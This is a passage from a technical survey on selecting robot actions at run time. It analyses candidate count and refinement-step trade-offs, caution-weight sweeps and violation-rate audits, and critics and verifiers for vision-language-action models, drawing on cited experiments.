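| 64 | 5,383 | 0.19 |
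| 1,024 | 3,105 | 0.32 |
| 2,048 | 1,958 | 0.51 |

At 1.25 ms per decision, a program that makes one decision at a time can complete at most 800 per second. The evaluation reached 5,254 per second, so it probably handled at least seven simulated robots in each batch.

Extra candidates add little delay for a single robot because there is spare capacity, but batching several robots uses that capacity up. With seven robots and 2,048 candidates each, the critics must score more than 14,000 actions at once. At 1,958 decisions per second, this batch would take about 3.6 ms, whereas a single robot's 2,048 candidates took 1.33 ms.

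The throughput figures also help explain why delay barely rises with the number of candidates. Going from 64 to 2,048 candidates adds about 0.33 ms of GPU work per decision, or 0.16 microseconds per candidate. The added 0.33 ms is about a quarter of the 1.25 ms that a decision takes anyway. If the GPU can do this work while the main processor is still issuing instructions, it adds almost no delay.

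On the same assumption, the delay would start to rise at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 candidates. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different hardware and the throughput figures include simulation time.

A robot with its own GPU needs a short delay so that each action arrives in time. A server that controls many robots also needs high throughput, as does a designer who has to simulate thousands of episodes to choose N. With GEM, these users have another reason to prefer 64 candidates to 2,048, because the larger set cuts throughput by more than 60%. A low N also helps a battery-powered robot, because energy use tends to depend more on the total computation than on the delay.

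### Large robot models

Large robot policies have much less spare capacity. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These models represent inputs and outputs as small units called tokens, and many generate an action's tokens one at a time.

To see what takes the time, suppose a model has 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, and the GPU can perform 100 trillion operations and read a terabyte of memory per second. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

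The model first processes the image and the instruction. If they come to 300 tokens, this takes about 4.2 trillion operations, or 42 ms with the GPU fully occupied. All the candidates start from the same image and instruction, so a good program does this step once and shares the result. Repeating it for each of 16 candidates would take almost 0.7 seconds.

To generate each action token, the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights, which takes 14 ms, while the arithmetic for one candidate takes only 0.14 ms. Sixteen candidates need about 2.2 ms of arithmetic per token, well below the reading time. So even a large model can generate several candidates in parallel with little extra delay, if the software reads the weights once per token for all of them.

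Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, timed OpenVLA and π0-FAST over 50 episodes of simulated robot tasks. Generating 16 candidate actions took 15.9 times as long as generating one with OpenVLA, and 3.2 times as long with π0-FAST. These figures don't include scoring the candidates, which would add more delay.

OpenVLA took 15.9 times as long to generate 16 candidates as to generate one, which suggests that its program generated them one after another. Choi and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's lack of efficient support for batches, so the slowdown reflects the software more than the limits of the GPU. For π0-FAST, each extra candidate added about 15% of the time needed for a single action. If one action took 100 ms with either model, 16 candidates would take about 1.6 seconds with OpenVLA and about 0.3 seconds with π0-FAST.

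Sequential passes through a large model also add delay. In another test, Choi and colleagues ran OpenVLA twice for each action. The first run measured how uncertain the model was, and the second used that measurement to adjust how the model processed the image. Evaluating 500 episodes took about 26 hours, versus 13 hours for a version that reused the measurement from the previous action. The second run raised success only from 63.3% to 64.6%.

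### Shortcut models: choosing T after training

Reducing T is the most direct way to cut the delay of a flow or diffusion policy, provided the policy still works with longer steps. The policy that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues train for this purpose, in a method called SORL, is a *shortcut model*, a network s(a, t, h) that takes three inputs: the unfinished action a, the time t on the path from noise to action, and the size h of the next step. Sampling starts from noise and repeats the following update T times, with h = 1/T:

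a ← a + h · s(a, t, h)

Training sets two kinds of target for the network:

1. For the smallest step, h = 1/8, the target is the direction from a noise sample to a recorded action, as in ordinary flow matching.
2. For a step of size 2h, the network first takes two steps of size h. The average of the two directions becomes the target for the single longer step.

Suppose the first half-step has direction 1 and the second has direction 3. Starting from 0, the action moves to 0.5 and then to 2. An ordinary flow model that took one full step in the first direction would end at 1. The shortcut model learns to use the average direction, 2, for the full step, so it ends at 2, just as the two half-steps do.

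The network learns steps of 1/4 from steps of 1/8, then steps of 1/2 from steps of 1/4, and so on. A one-step action therefore depends on three rounds of approximation. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a limit on how far the generated actions can be from the data, and part of it comes from these rounds. If each round adds an error of at most ε, this part is proportional to:

ε · log₂(8h)

It equals 3ε for one step (h = 1) and zero for eight steps (h = 1/8). The limit also contains a factor that can grow as the steps get shorter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more steps always help. The theorem also assumes that both kinds of training error are small.

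The third part of SORL's training changes the policy to raise the critic's estimate. The program generates an action in one, two, four or eight steps, chosen at random, then works back through every step to calculate how to adjust the network. Using fewer steps makes training faster. The critic receives the number of steps as an extra input, so it can give different estimates for a one-step policy and an eight-step policy. This should reduce the mismatch between the critic and the policy when designers change T, but it doesn't address the mismatch from changing N.

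The main tests covered 40 tasks in eight simulated environments, usually with four refinement steps. SORL had a higher average success rate in five of them than ten other methods, whose scores came from an earlier paper. It led clearly on AntMaze-Large, with 89% against 81% for the runner-up, and on AntSoccer-Arena, with 69% against 60%. Two of its other leads were one percentage point, and on AntMaze-Giant it reached 9% while the best method reached 26%.

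Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested the effect of T alone by training policies with up to eight steps and varying the number of steps at run time. Success generally improved as T increased. In the combined test of T and N described earlier, the policies trained with less computation used at most one, two or four steps in training, and the gains leveled off at around four. T can't usefully go above eight, because the network never learns a step shorter than 1/8.

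The extra steps took little time in their tests. On a simulated task where a robot arm moves one cube, SORL ran on an RTX 3090 GPU about as fast as FQL, a policy that generates actions in a single pass. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, four flow passes would take about 0.12 ms. Other work in each cycle, such as the simulation, could easily hide a difference that small. The same three extra passes would be much more noticeable with a large network.

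### Dividing a control cycle between N and T

When passes are slow, designers must choose whether to use the available time for more candidates or more refinement. The figures in the following example are assumptions chosen to show the method.

A robot makes 50 decisions per second and spends half of each 20 ms cycle on sensing and communication, which leaves 10 ms for choosing an action. One pass through its proposer takes 1 ms for up to 16 candidates. Beyond that, the time grows in proportion to N. Scoring takes as long as one more pass, so for 16 or more candidates:

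delay = (T + 1) × N/16 ms

With 10 ms available, N can be at most 160/(T + 1). As in the earlier mug example, the standard deviation is 2 points for the proposals' true values and 1 point for the critic's errors. This example also assumes that using fewer than eight refinement steps lowers the proposals' average value by the amounts shown.

| T | Largest N | Gain from selection | Loss from fewer steps | Net gain |
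|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 53 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 17 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Four steps and 32 candidates give the best result, but two steps do almost as well. The gain from selection grows slowly when there are many candidates, so going from 32 to 80 adds only 0.6 points, while going from one step to four adds 1.3. Using fewer than 16 candidates would save no time, because a pass takes 1 ms even for one candidate.

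The gains in the third column assume that the critic's errors follow a bell curve, so designers should replace them with measured returns. They can measure the values in the fourth column by running the policy with N = 1 at each value of T.

For networks as small as those of Lin and colleagues, delay barely limits the choice of T and N. Ten passes and the ranking of 32 candidates took less than half a millisecond, so a 10 ms limit would allow both the highest useful T and the best N found in testing.

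The choice is hardest when the software can't process candidates in batches, as with OpenVLA. In the example, each pass for each candidate would then add 1 ms. If scoring still took 1 ms, N × T could be at most 9. Nine candidates with one step each would give a net gain of about 1.2 points, four with two steps about 1.1, two with four steps about 0.8, and one with eight steps about 0. Adding support for batches would raise the best net gain from about 1.2 to 3.5 points.

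## Tuning caution after training and checking the result

Changing λ or w adds no delay or memory use, so the computing limits on N and T don't apply to these weights. Designers choose them by running trials to measure how they affect behavior.

### Sweeping λ and w

The procedure resembles the one for choosing N, but it needs a measure of risk as well as return:

1. **Freeze the networks.** Keep N and T fixed too, because changing either one changes the candidates that λ and w act on.
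2. **Choose a risk measure and a limit in advance.** A count of real accidents, such as bottles knocked over, is better than any score that the networks compute.
3. **List the settings to test.** Five values of each weight give 25 combinations. The program can first apply them all to recorded states without moving the robot, and designers can drop any setting that nearly always picks the same actions as another.
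4. **Run trials from the same starting states**, beginning with the most cautious setting.
5. **Plot return against risk**, with one point per setting.
6. **Choose the highest return within the risk limit.**
7. **Confirm that setting on fresh trials**, and report only those results.

Suppose trials of the mug robot gave these invented results:

| λ | w | Mug picked up | Bottle knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
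| 0 | 0 | 78% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 81% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 75% | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 62% | 1% |

With a limit of 3%, the choice is λ = 1 and w = 0.4. A limit of 2% requires w = 1, which lowers success by 5 points. The setting λ = 0 and w = 0 is not the best choice at any limit, because λ = 1 and w = 0.4 does better on both measures.

A sweep of 25 settings with 100 attempts each takes 2,500 attempts, or about 42 hours of robot time at one minute per attempt. Even then, the setting that scores best may only have been lucky. If every setting really knocked the bottle over 2% of the time, each would have a 13% chance of finishing its 100 attempts without an accident, so about three of the 25 would look perfectly safe. Returns have the same problem. If all 25 settings were equally good and each average return had a standard error of 3 points, the highest average would be about 6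 points too high.

Fresh trials remove this bias, but measuring the rate of rare accidents takes many of them. After n trials without an accident, designers can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without an accident.

Trials are easier to run in a simulator, but its accidents must resemble real ones. Tuning on either a robot or a simulator means the system is no longer purely offline, because its settings come from new interaction even if its networks learned only from fixed data. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the balance between caution and performance is very hard to tune offline with any such method, because designers can't simply try out policies on the real system and estimating a policy's return from recorded data is still an open problem.

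### The settings chosen for GEM

Wang and colleagues swept λ and the final value of w on trained networks, and chose one pair of values for each group of tasks:

| Tasks | λ | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (running, hopping and walking) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Maze2D | 1 | 0.4 |
| AntMaze | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The AntMaze setting gives critic disagreement a large weight. If two critics estimate 10 and 12, their mean is 11 and their standard deviation is 1, so λ = 3.5 gives 11 − 3.5 = 7.5, well below either estimate.

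The support weight falls during each episode along half a cosine wave:

w(t) = w_end + ½(1 − w_end)(1 + cos(πt/H))

Here t is the current step and H is the maximum episode length. With w_end = 0.4, the weight w is 1 at the start, 0.7 halfway through and 0.4 at the end. Its average over a full episode is 0.7, so a constant weight of 0.4 would give much less support. An episode that ends early never reaches the low values, and after a quarter of the maximum length w is still about 0.91.

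Every setting in the sweep therefore begins with w = 1, and changing w_end has little effect on the first steps. None of the ablations compares the schedule with a constant weight, so there is no evidence that lowering w during an episode helps.

Wang and colleagues say they selected the settings with a "held-out validation protocol" and then measured test performance. They don't describe how they separated the validation episodes from the test episodes, but choosing one setting per group instead of one per task limits how closely the settings could fit lucky results.

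They also plotted average score against the violation rate for different values of the weight w_end. A *violation* is a decision in which the selected action's standardized log-density, z, is below −2. They report that raising w_end typically reduces violations but lowers the score somewhat.

### Removing support or pessimism

To test each term separately, Wang and colleagues removed it from the score at N = 1,024 and kept the other settings. Their overall averages are:

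| Version | Change in score | Standard deviation across tasks | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | – | – | 0.69% |
| No support term (w = 0) | −11.57 | 37.56 | 21.69% |
| No pessimism (λ = 0) | −2.04 | 16.02 | 0.85% |

The averages conceal large differences between groups of tasks, which the individual results make clear:

| Tasks | Average change without support | Average change without pessimism |
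|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion tasks | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 3 Maze2D tasks | −107.0 | −5.4 |
| 6 AntMaze tasks | −14.6 | −8.7 |

The support term is essential in Maze2D, while neither term makes much difference in locomotion. In AntMaze, removing the support term lowers scores on three tasks by between 31 and 69 points but raises the score on antmaze-medium-diverse by 68.

Three of the AntMaze tasks score 6 or less even with the full method, so removing a term could hardly lower their scores. The AntMaze averages may therefore understate how much the terms matter on tasks the policy can solve.

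Pessimism has a smaller but fairly consistent effect. Removing it lowered the score in 14 of the 18 tasks and raised it in two. Half of the total loss came from a 37-point drop on antmaze-medium-play. Scores on that task vary by about 33 points between training runs, so the average loss is uncertain.

The changes listed for the 18 tasks also don't match the published averages. They average −22.9 without support and −4.1 without pessimism, about twice the published −11.57 and −2.04, even though Wang and colleagues describe the published figures as averages of the per-task changes. In both sets of figures, both changes are negative and removing support has the larger effect.

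In Maze2D, going from no support to the chosen schedule both raised return and lowered violations, so adding support does not always trade return for safety. That trade-off can begin only once w is high enough to exclude the badly overrated actions. Designers should therefore include w = 0 in the sweep to see whether they are on the rising or falling part of the curve.

### What the violation rate can detect

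The violation rate has a blind spot when N is small. Suppose the selected action has z = −x. All the z values in a set sum to zero, so the other N candidates must have z values that sum to x, and the squares of those values sum to at least x²/N. The squares of all N + 1 values sum to N + 1, which gives:

x² + x²/N ≤ N + 1, and therefore x² ≤ N

So z can't fall below −√N. With N = 4, the lowest possible value is exactly −2, which doesn't count as a violation. No violation can be recorded until N is at least 5, however dangerous the selected actions are.

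This explains part of GEM's published curve. The violation rate is 0% at N = 1, 0.27% at N = 64 and 0.55% at N = 2,048. The zero at N = 1 follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of safety. The doubling between 64 and 2,048 is more informative because both sets are large enough for violations to show up.

The violation rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate for random choice. If the candidates came from a single bell curve that the behavior model fitted exactly, picking one at random would produce a violation about 4–5% of the time for actions with up to eight dimensions. In any set, at most a fifth of the candidates can have z of −2 or lower, so the violation rate for random choice cannot exceed 20%. GEM without support reached 21.69%, so ranking by value alone favored rare actions.

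Using the rate to judge w is partly circular, because the same behavior model supplies both the support term and the audit. Suppose a wins at weight w and b wins at a higher weight w′. Writing V for the rest of the score:

- At w: V(a) + w · z(a) ≥ V(b) + w · z(b)
- At w′: V(b) + w′ · z(b) ≥ V(a) + w′ · z(a)

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(z(b) − z(a)) ≥ 0, so b is at least as typical as a. For a fixed set of candidates, raising w can therefore never turn an acceptable choice into a violation, even if the behavior model is completely wrong. The violation rate can rise only if the new choices lead the robot into different states or the random draws differ. A falling rate confirms that the program applies the weight, but it is little evidence that the robot is safer.

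Like the support term, the violation rate depends on the other candidates. When Wang and colleagues drew candidates from the behavior model instead of the actor, the rate rose from 0.69% to 1.44%. Yet the selected actions became more typical, as measured by their average distance to the behavior model's nearest peak, which fell from 0.273 to 0.240.

A low violation rate doesn't mean that the policy works, either. On antmaze-large-diverse, GEM had violations in only 0.19% of decisions but scored 1.00. Its violation rate was highest on antmaze-medium-play, at 3.56%, but it scored 76.36 there.

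Several other measures would make the audit more independent:

- **Accidents and other bad outcomes in trials**, which don't depend on any model.
- **Raw log-density under a second behavior model**, trained on separate data. Designers could flag any action whose log-density is lower than that of 95% of held-out recorded actions. This would also detect a candidate set that lies entirely outside the data.
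- **Distance to recorded actions in similar states**, which requires no density model but does require a sensible way to measure similarity.

### Two sets of scores for the same method

Wang and colleagues give two sets of scores for GEM, one in the main benchmark comparison and one in the appendix. Both are averages over three training runs. They also say that they kept the chosen settings fixed for the later experiments, so the scores should be similar. Some differ greatly:

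| Task | Main comparison | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 100.08 | 74.89 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 82.67 | 11.76 |
| antmaze-large-play | 37.33 | 5.00 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 37.00 | 1.00 |
| maze2d-umaze | 59.03 | 154.13 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 81.74 | 72.79 |

The two sets of scores probably come from different networks, settings or evaluation programs. Variation between training runs can't easily explain the gap on hopper-medium, where the appendix gives a standard deviation of only 0.54. Choosing the best results for the main comparison can't fully explain the differences either, because the appendix score for maze2d-umaze is much higher than the one in the main comparison.

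The choice of scores changes how GEM compares with IQL, the method on which its training is based:

| Tasks | IQL | GEM, main comparison | GEM, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 81.63 | 89.65 | 83.97 |
| AntMaze | 57.17 | 66.28 | 37.87 |
| Maze2D | 46.23 | 88.93 | 109.08 |

GEM leads IQL in Maze2D in both sets. Its lead in locomotion falls from 8 points to about 2, and its 9-point lead in AntMaze becomes a 19-point deficit. The results therefore don't establish that GEM's selection rule improves on IQL in AntMaze.

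The ablations are more reliable than this comparison because they change one part of the score while using the same networks. But they measure effects in the weaker AntMaze system and can't explain the 66.28 in the main comparison.

### A threshold that needs no robot trials

λ and w have no natural scale, so designers can't tell from the numbers alone how often a setting will change the robot's behavior. Sun and Cheng (2025), in *LRT-Diffusion*, let designers set a rate instead. Their diffusion policy has two outputs: one imitates the whole dataset, and the other imitates the 20% of recorded actions with the highest estimated advantage. A gate controls how far each action moves from the typical output toward the high-advantage one.

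At each of 50 refinement steps, both outputs predict the center of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, from which the next version of the action could come. After drawing that version, the program calculates:

evidence = (squared distance from the typical center − squared distance from the high-advantage center) / (2σ²)

Suppose the typical center is 0, the high-advantage center is 1 and σ = 1. A draw of 0.8 gives (0.64 − 0.04)/2 = 0.3 in favor of the high-advantage output, while a draw of 0.2 gives −0.3. The program adds up the evidence over the steps, and the total ℓ sets the gate for the next step:

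gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − τ)/δ))

A gate of 0 keeps the step at the typical center, and a gate of 1 moves it to the high-advantage center. The gate is half open when ℓ equals the threshold τ, and a smaller δ makes it open more abruptly.

Sun and Cheng choose a rate α, generate 3,000 to 5,000 actions for held-out states, and set τ to the total that a share α of those actions exceeds. Changing τ changes the actions, so they repeat this six times. The calibration needs no retraining or robot trials.

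They call α the false-activation rate, or how often the gate would open if the typical output were correct. But in their published algorithm, the calibration runs use the same gated sampler as the deployed policy. So in states like those used for calibration, α is effectively the share of all generated actions whose evidence ends above the threshold. It doesn't measure how often opening the gate is a mistake, or how often the robot has an accident.

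Very small values of α also need more calibration runs. With 5,000 runs, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most α plus 1.9 percentage points. This is useful at α = 20%, but at α = 0.1% it guarantees only a rate below about 2%.

Sun and Cheng compared the gate with a policy that shifts each refinement step in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. To measure risk, they counted an action as out of distribution if it was unusually far from the actions recorded in the 50 most similar states. The gate doesn't use this measure, so the audit is more independent than GEM's.

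| Dataset | Return, gate | Return, critic guidance | Out of distribution, gate | Out of distribution, critic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 329 | 363 | 1.84% | 6.32% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 558 | 598 | 1.14% | 13.13% |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 315 | 373 | 0.41% | 3.76% |
| hopper-medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.21% | 9.30% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.61% | 5.11% |
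| walker2d-medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.79% | 5.28% |

On the medium-replay datasets, which contain the varied experience of a policy still in training, the gate greatly reduced out-of-distribution actions but lowered the return by 7–16%. It was much less useful on the medium datasets. On walker2d-medium, it lowered the return by three-quarters and roughly doubled the number of out-of-distribution actions.

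Combining the gate with critic guidance gave the highest return on all six datasets, but each lead was smaller than the combined method's standard deviation across runs. Sun and Cheng chose the settings for every method by evaluation return, and the combination had 25 settings to choose from, compared with five for each method alone, so its best result was more likely to be high by chance. Calibration can make the gate open at a chosen rate without trials, but finding the best rate still required them.

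### Less caution when acting than when training

Lowering λ or w after training lets the robot act less cautiously than the policy used to train the critic. In many offline methods, one policy both supplies the next actions in the critic's targets and controls the robot. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mildly Constrained Evaluation Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a strong imitation constraint keeps the targets stable but can also limit the robot's performance, which is a reason to relax it after training.

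They show this in a small maze with 99 random trajectories and one expert trajectory. The constrained policy made poor moves near the start, where the estimated values were low and the imitation term dominated. But always taking the same critic's highest-valued action gave an optimal policy.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to train two policies at once. A strictly constrained policy supplies the critic's targets, and a mildly constrained one learns from the critic and controls the robot. On nine locomotion datasets, this raised the average score of TD3+BC from 70.0 to 81.9. Weakening the constraint in the original method was riskier, because on five of the nine datasets some of the weaker constraints they tested made the critic's estimates explode.

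The average score of AWAC, a weighted-cloning method, rose from 68.3 to 79.9. This gain has two possible causes, because the second policy also used a policy gradient instead of weighted cloning, a change that Park and colleagues found helpful by itself. For a diffusion policy that already selected among samples at run time, the score rose only from 85.0 to 86.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that the selection had already loosened the constraint.

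A milder constraint can also lower scores. The TD3+BC version fell from 87.1 to 71.5 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and from 91.7 to 80.1 on hopper-medium-expert. Half of each dataset comes from an expert, so staying close to the data is a good strategy on these tasks.

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with run-time selection on simulated humanoid robots. They added random noise to the original policy's action to make 20 to 100 candidates, and executed the one with the highest estimated value. Run-time selection beat the second policy on the medium dataset but not on the other two. But the second policy's constraint is fixed during training, so designers must train another policy to try a different level. Run-time weights let them test many levels with the same networks.

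### Searching over learned behaviors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Design from Policies*, adjust a description of the behavior instead of scoring individual actions. Their method, DROP, sorts the recorded trajectories by return and divides them into subsets. It learns an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each subset. It also learns a policy that imitates any subset when given its embedding. A critic estimates the value of an action under each embedding, and training lowers its estimates for unfamiliar embeddings.

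At each state, the program starts from the known embeddings, repeatedly adjusts each one to raise the critic's estimate, and acts according to the best result. Liu and colleagues compared four versions on halfcheetah-medium-expert. Adjusting the embeddings worked better than choosing among the known ones, and choosing again at every state worked better than keeping one choice for the whole episode. Across 12 tasks, DROP's estimated probability of outperforming its two closest predecessors averaged more than 80%.

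The number of adjustment steps could act as a caution setting. With no steps, the robot imitates one of the recorded groups, and each step can take it farther from them. The penalty on unfamiliar embeddings is fixed during training, so designers can later limit the search by using fewer steps, but they can't correct a penalty that was too weak. The steps run in sequence and add delay, whereas changing λ or w does not.

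### Policies that take a caution level as input

In all the GEM experiments, changing λ or w changes how actions are chosen but not the later actions assumed in the critics' estimates. Training a policy to act at many levels of caution can avoid this mismatch. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces one such method, LION, which lets the user set the balance between imitation and estimated return at run time.

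*Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023), a follow-up on setting this balance automatically, describes the training:

1. Train several models on the dataset to predict the next state and reward, and a behavior model to predict the recorded actions.
2. Pick a starting state and a random caution level, and give the level to the policy as an extra input.
3. Let the policy act in the predicted environment for a whole trajectory at that level.
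4. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted return while staying close to the behavior model, with the caution level setting the balance.

Because the caution level stays the same throughout each imagined trajectory, training accounts for how the policy will act later. The user can start near pure imitation and move gradually toward higher predicted returns, stopping if the behavior gets worse. Tuning can then happen during normal operation, but the trials still take place on the real system. Errors in the learned environment models can also lead the policy to choose poor actions, especially at the least cautious levels.

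*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead makes the caution level an input to the critic, expressed as a confidence level. The critic's estimates are provably conservative at any chosen level. During an episode, the agent adjusts the level based on its observations so far, so a user doesn't have to set it. The method outperformed existing conservative methods in several tests where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions. Those tests didn't cover continuous commands, which robot arms need.

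## Selecting actions for large robot models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are first trained on images and text, then learn motor control from robot demonstrations. Most VLAs output an *action chunk*, a plan for the next several control steps, so each candidate in this section is a whole chunk.

Selection is attractive here because training these models takes a lot of compute and data. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026, *RLDX-1 Technical Report*) trained a VLA for humanoid and other robots on about 1.5 million episodes, roughly a tenth of which they generated with video models. The first of three training stages took 64 data-center GPUs about 195 hours. The critic they later added to rank the model's actions needed only 10,000 training steps on stored features. Retraining also often requires people to record new demonstrations on a robot.

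### Scoring with a critic

RLDX-1 trains its critics with IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions. At each decision, it samples eight chunks, scores each by the lower of two critics' estimates, and executes the chunk with the highest score. Taking the lower of two estimates is the same as setting λ = 1. The score has no support term, so it does not penalize an unusual chunk that both critics overrate. Kim and colleagues tested this selection method only on a physical robot, and the results are described below.

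Simulated tests show that omitting a support term can hurt performance. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, a VLA with about half a billion parameters, on five demonstrations for each task in LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. They then trained several critics on the same demonstrations and used each one to choose among eight chunks.

| Scorer | Average success |
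|---|---|
| None (one chunk) | 39.8% |
| Ordinary critic | 37.9% |
| Critic trained to give unfamiliar actions low values | 42.2% |
| VGAS | 49.0% |
| VGAS without its closeness term | 36.4% |
| VGAS without its value-learning loss | 45.5% |

Selection with the ordinary critic did slightly worse than no selection. All the demonstrations were successful, so the critic was trained on no failed grasps and could only extrapolate the value of anything unusual.

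VGAS adds a penalty for distance from the demonstration. For a candidate chunk in a recorded state, the critic trains toward:

target = y − β · (weighted distance from the recorded chunk)²

Here y is the usual value target for the recorded chunk. Position errors count five times as much as errors in rotation or grip. With β = 5, a candidate that misses the recorded position by 0.2 units along one axis throughout the chunk gets a target 1 point lower. The same error in one rotation coordinate lowers the target by 0.2 points.

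This penalty serves as the support term, with β in place of w, but β is fixed during training. In a test on ten of the tasks, raising β from 1 to 10 changed success by only 0.72 points.

On the same ten tasks, success was 52.0% with one candidate, 60.2% with four, 60.6% with eight and 61.2% with 16. The closeness penalty may not be the only reason success levels off rather than falls. Xu and colleagues also used best-of-N in the critic's training targets, as EMaQ does, which reduces the mismatch between the critic and the policy in use.

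### Scoring by closeness to successful actions

A scorer can also rely on closeness alone. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, trained a *verifier*, a separate network that scores candidates, as follows:

1. At each state in a successful recording, sample eight chunks from the policy.
2. Measure how far the first ten steps of each chunk are from the recorded steps.
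3. For every pair of chunks, train the verifier to give the closer one a higher score.

At run time there is no recording to compare the candidates with, so the verifier has to predict which one is most like the action in a successful attempt.

They tested it on LIBERO with a SmolVLA policy whose training they had stopped early, after 5,000 steps. Using eight candidates raised the success rate from 54.1% to 76.4% over 2,000 episodes. A policy trained for 10,000 steps gained less, rising from 83.2% to 90.4%. On LIBERO-plus, which changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and object layout, the same policy rose only from 20.9% to 25.6%.

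The 22-point gain doesn't show that this verifier is better than VGAS, which gained 9 points. The verifier learned from LIBERO's official demonstrations and additional successful attempts, whereas VGAS had five demonstrations per task. The verifier also received image features from a version of the policy trained for 20,000 steps, so some of the gain may come from that better-trained policy.

Closeness acts as an implicit support term, because a chunk unlike any successful action should get a low score. But the verifier doesn't estimate return, so designers can't trade support against return as they can with λ and w.

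Scoring actions by their closeness to the recorded action can also fail when there are two good ways to act. Suppose half the recorded reaches for the mug pass the bottle on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. The proposer supplies a left reach and a reach at 0, which hits the bottle. Each is closer to the recorded action in half the comparisons, so the verifier learns to score them equally. VGAS's squared distance does worse here, because it averages 2 for the left reach and 1 for the collision, so the collision gets the higher target.

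### Scoring by the model's own confidence

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that generates actions token by token already assigns a probability to each candidate, so the simplest way to choose is to pick the most probable one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that this sometimes helps. But fine-tuned models often memorize their demonstrations, and then nearly every sample is the same.

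Their method, MG-Select, measures how much the input changes the model's predictions. For each candidate, the program does the following:

1. At each token, record the model's probabilities P for the next token, given the full input.
2. Hide the instruction, the robot's joint readings or both, and record the new probabilities Q.
3. Calculate the difference KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)), where x runs over the possible tokens.
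4. Add up these differences over a chosen range of tokens, and execute the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose the model has two possible tokens and considers them equally likely when the instruction is hidden. The difference is 0.51 if the full input changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, but only 0.02 if it changes them to 60% and 40%. A high total means the full input made the model much more certain.

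This score is a poor substitute for a support term because the difference at each token depends on the tokens already chosen, not on the one chosen next. A candidate's last token can therefore have a very low probability under the model without lowering the score. Scoring by plain probability would penalize that token.

Jang and colleagues tested MG-Select with a VLA called π0-FAST on eight pick-and-place tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The table gives success rates.

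| Demonstrations per task | No selection | MG-Select | MG-Select with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 17.0% | 22.6% | 31.0% |
| 300 | 43.2% | 46.5% | 46.9% |

The extra training hides parts of the input at random during fine-tuning, so that the model gives sensible predictions without them. It also changes the policy, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of ranking alone. Jang and colleagues highlight a relative gain of 168%, from 5.3% to 14.2%. Without the extra training, selection added 1.9 points.

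### Focusing the scorer on decisive moments

A scorer can also learn from failures. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to distinguish actions in a policy's successful attempts from those in its failed ones. The usual labels are crude because they mark every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the harmless steps before the mistake. During much of an attempt, such as when the arm moves through free space, the candidate actions are nearly identical and the choice hardly matters.

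DIVER gives more weight to states where the candidates differ:

1. At each recorded state, sample several chunks and take the policy's internal representation of each one.
2. Calculate the variance of these representations.
3. Standardize the variance within the attempt to get u, and weight the state by exp(βu) when training the classifier.

With β = 1, a state whose variance is one standard deviation above average counts about 2.7 times as much as an average state. At run time, the program executes the candidate that the classifier scores as most typical of success.

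DIVER raised success by up to 13.6 percentage points over sampling a single chunk, across several sets of tasks and two policies, π0 and π0.5. Its lead over the best competing scorer was at most 3.4 points. On LIBERO-Long, which consists of ten LIBERO tasks and was tested with 20 episodes per task, a 3.4-point lead would be about seven of the 200 episodes. The competing scorers included MG-Select and TACO. TACO scores candidates only by their similarity to the training data.

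DIVER has no support term. Its score compares how common an action is in successful and failed attempts, so the action's overall rarity cancels out, as it does in *Generative Value Classifier*. The classifier was trained on data from the same policy that proposes the candidates, which offers some protection because ordinary candidates should resemble that data.

### Adding noise to get different candidates

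Several of these systems sample with extra randomness to give the scorer more varied candidates. For a model that generates tokens, designers raise the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. For a flow model, they multiply the starting noise by the temperature. Kim and colleagues used temperatures from 1.5 to 2.0.

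Scaling up the starting noise gives the network inputs unlike those it saw in training. A SmolVLA chunk has 50 steps of 32 numbers, so its starting noise is a vector of 1,600 random numbers. The Euclidean norm of this vector is almost always between 38 and 42. Multiplying the noise by 1.2 raises the norm to about 48, which practically never occurs in training. The network therefore has to extrapolate from the first refinement step, although the resulting action may still be reasonable.

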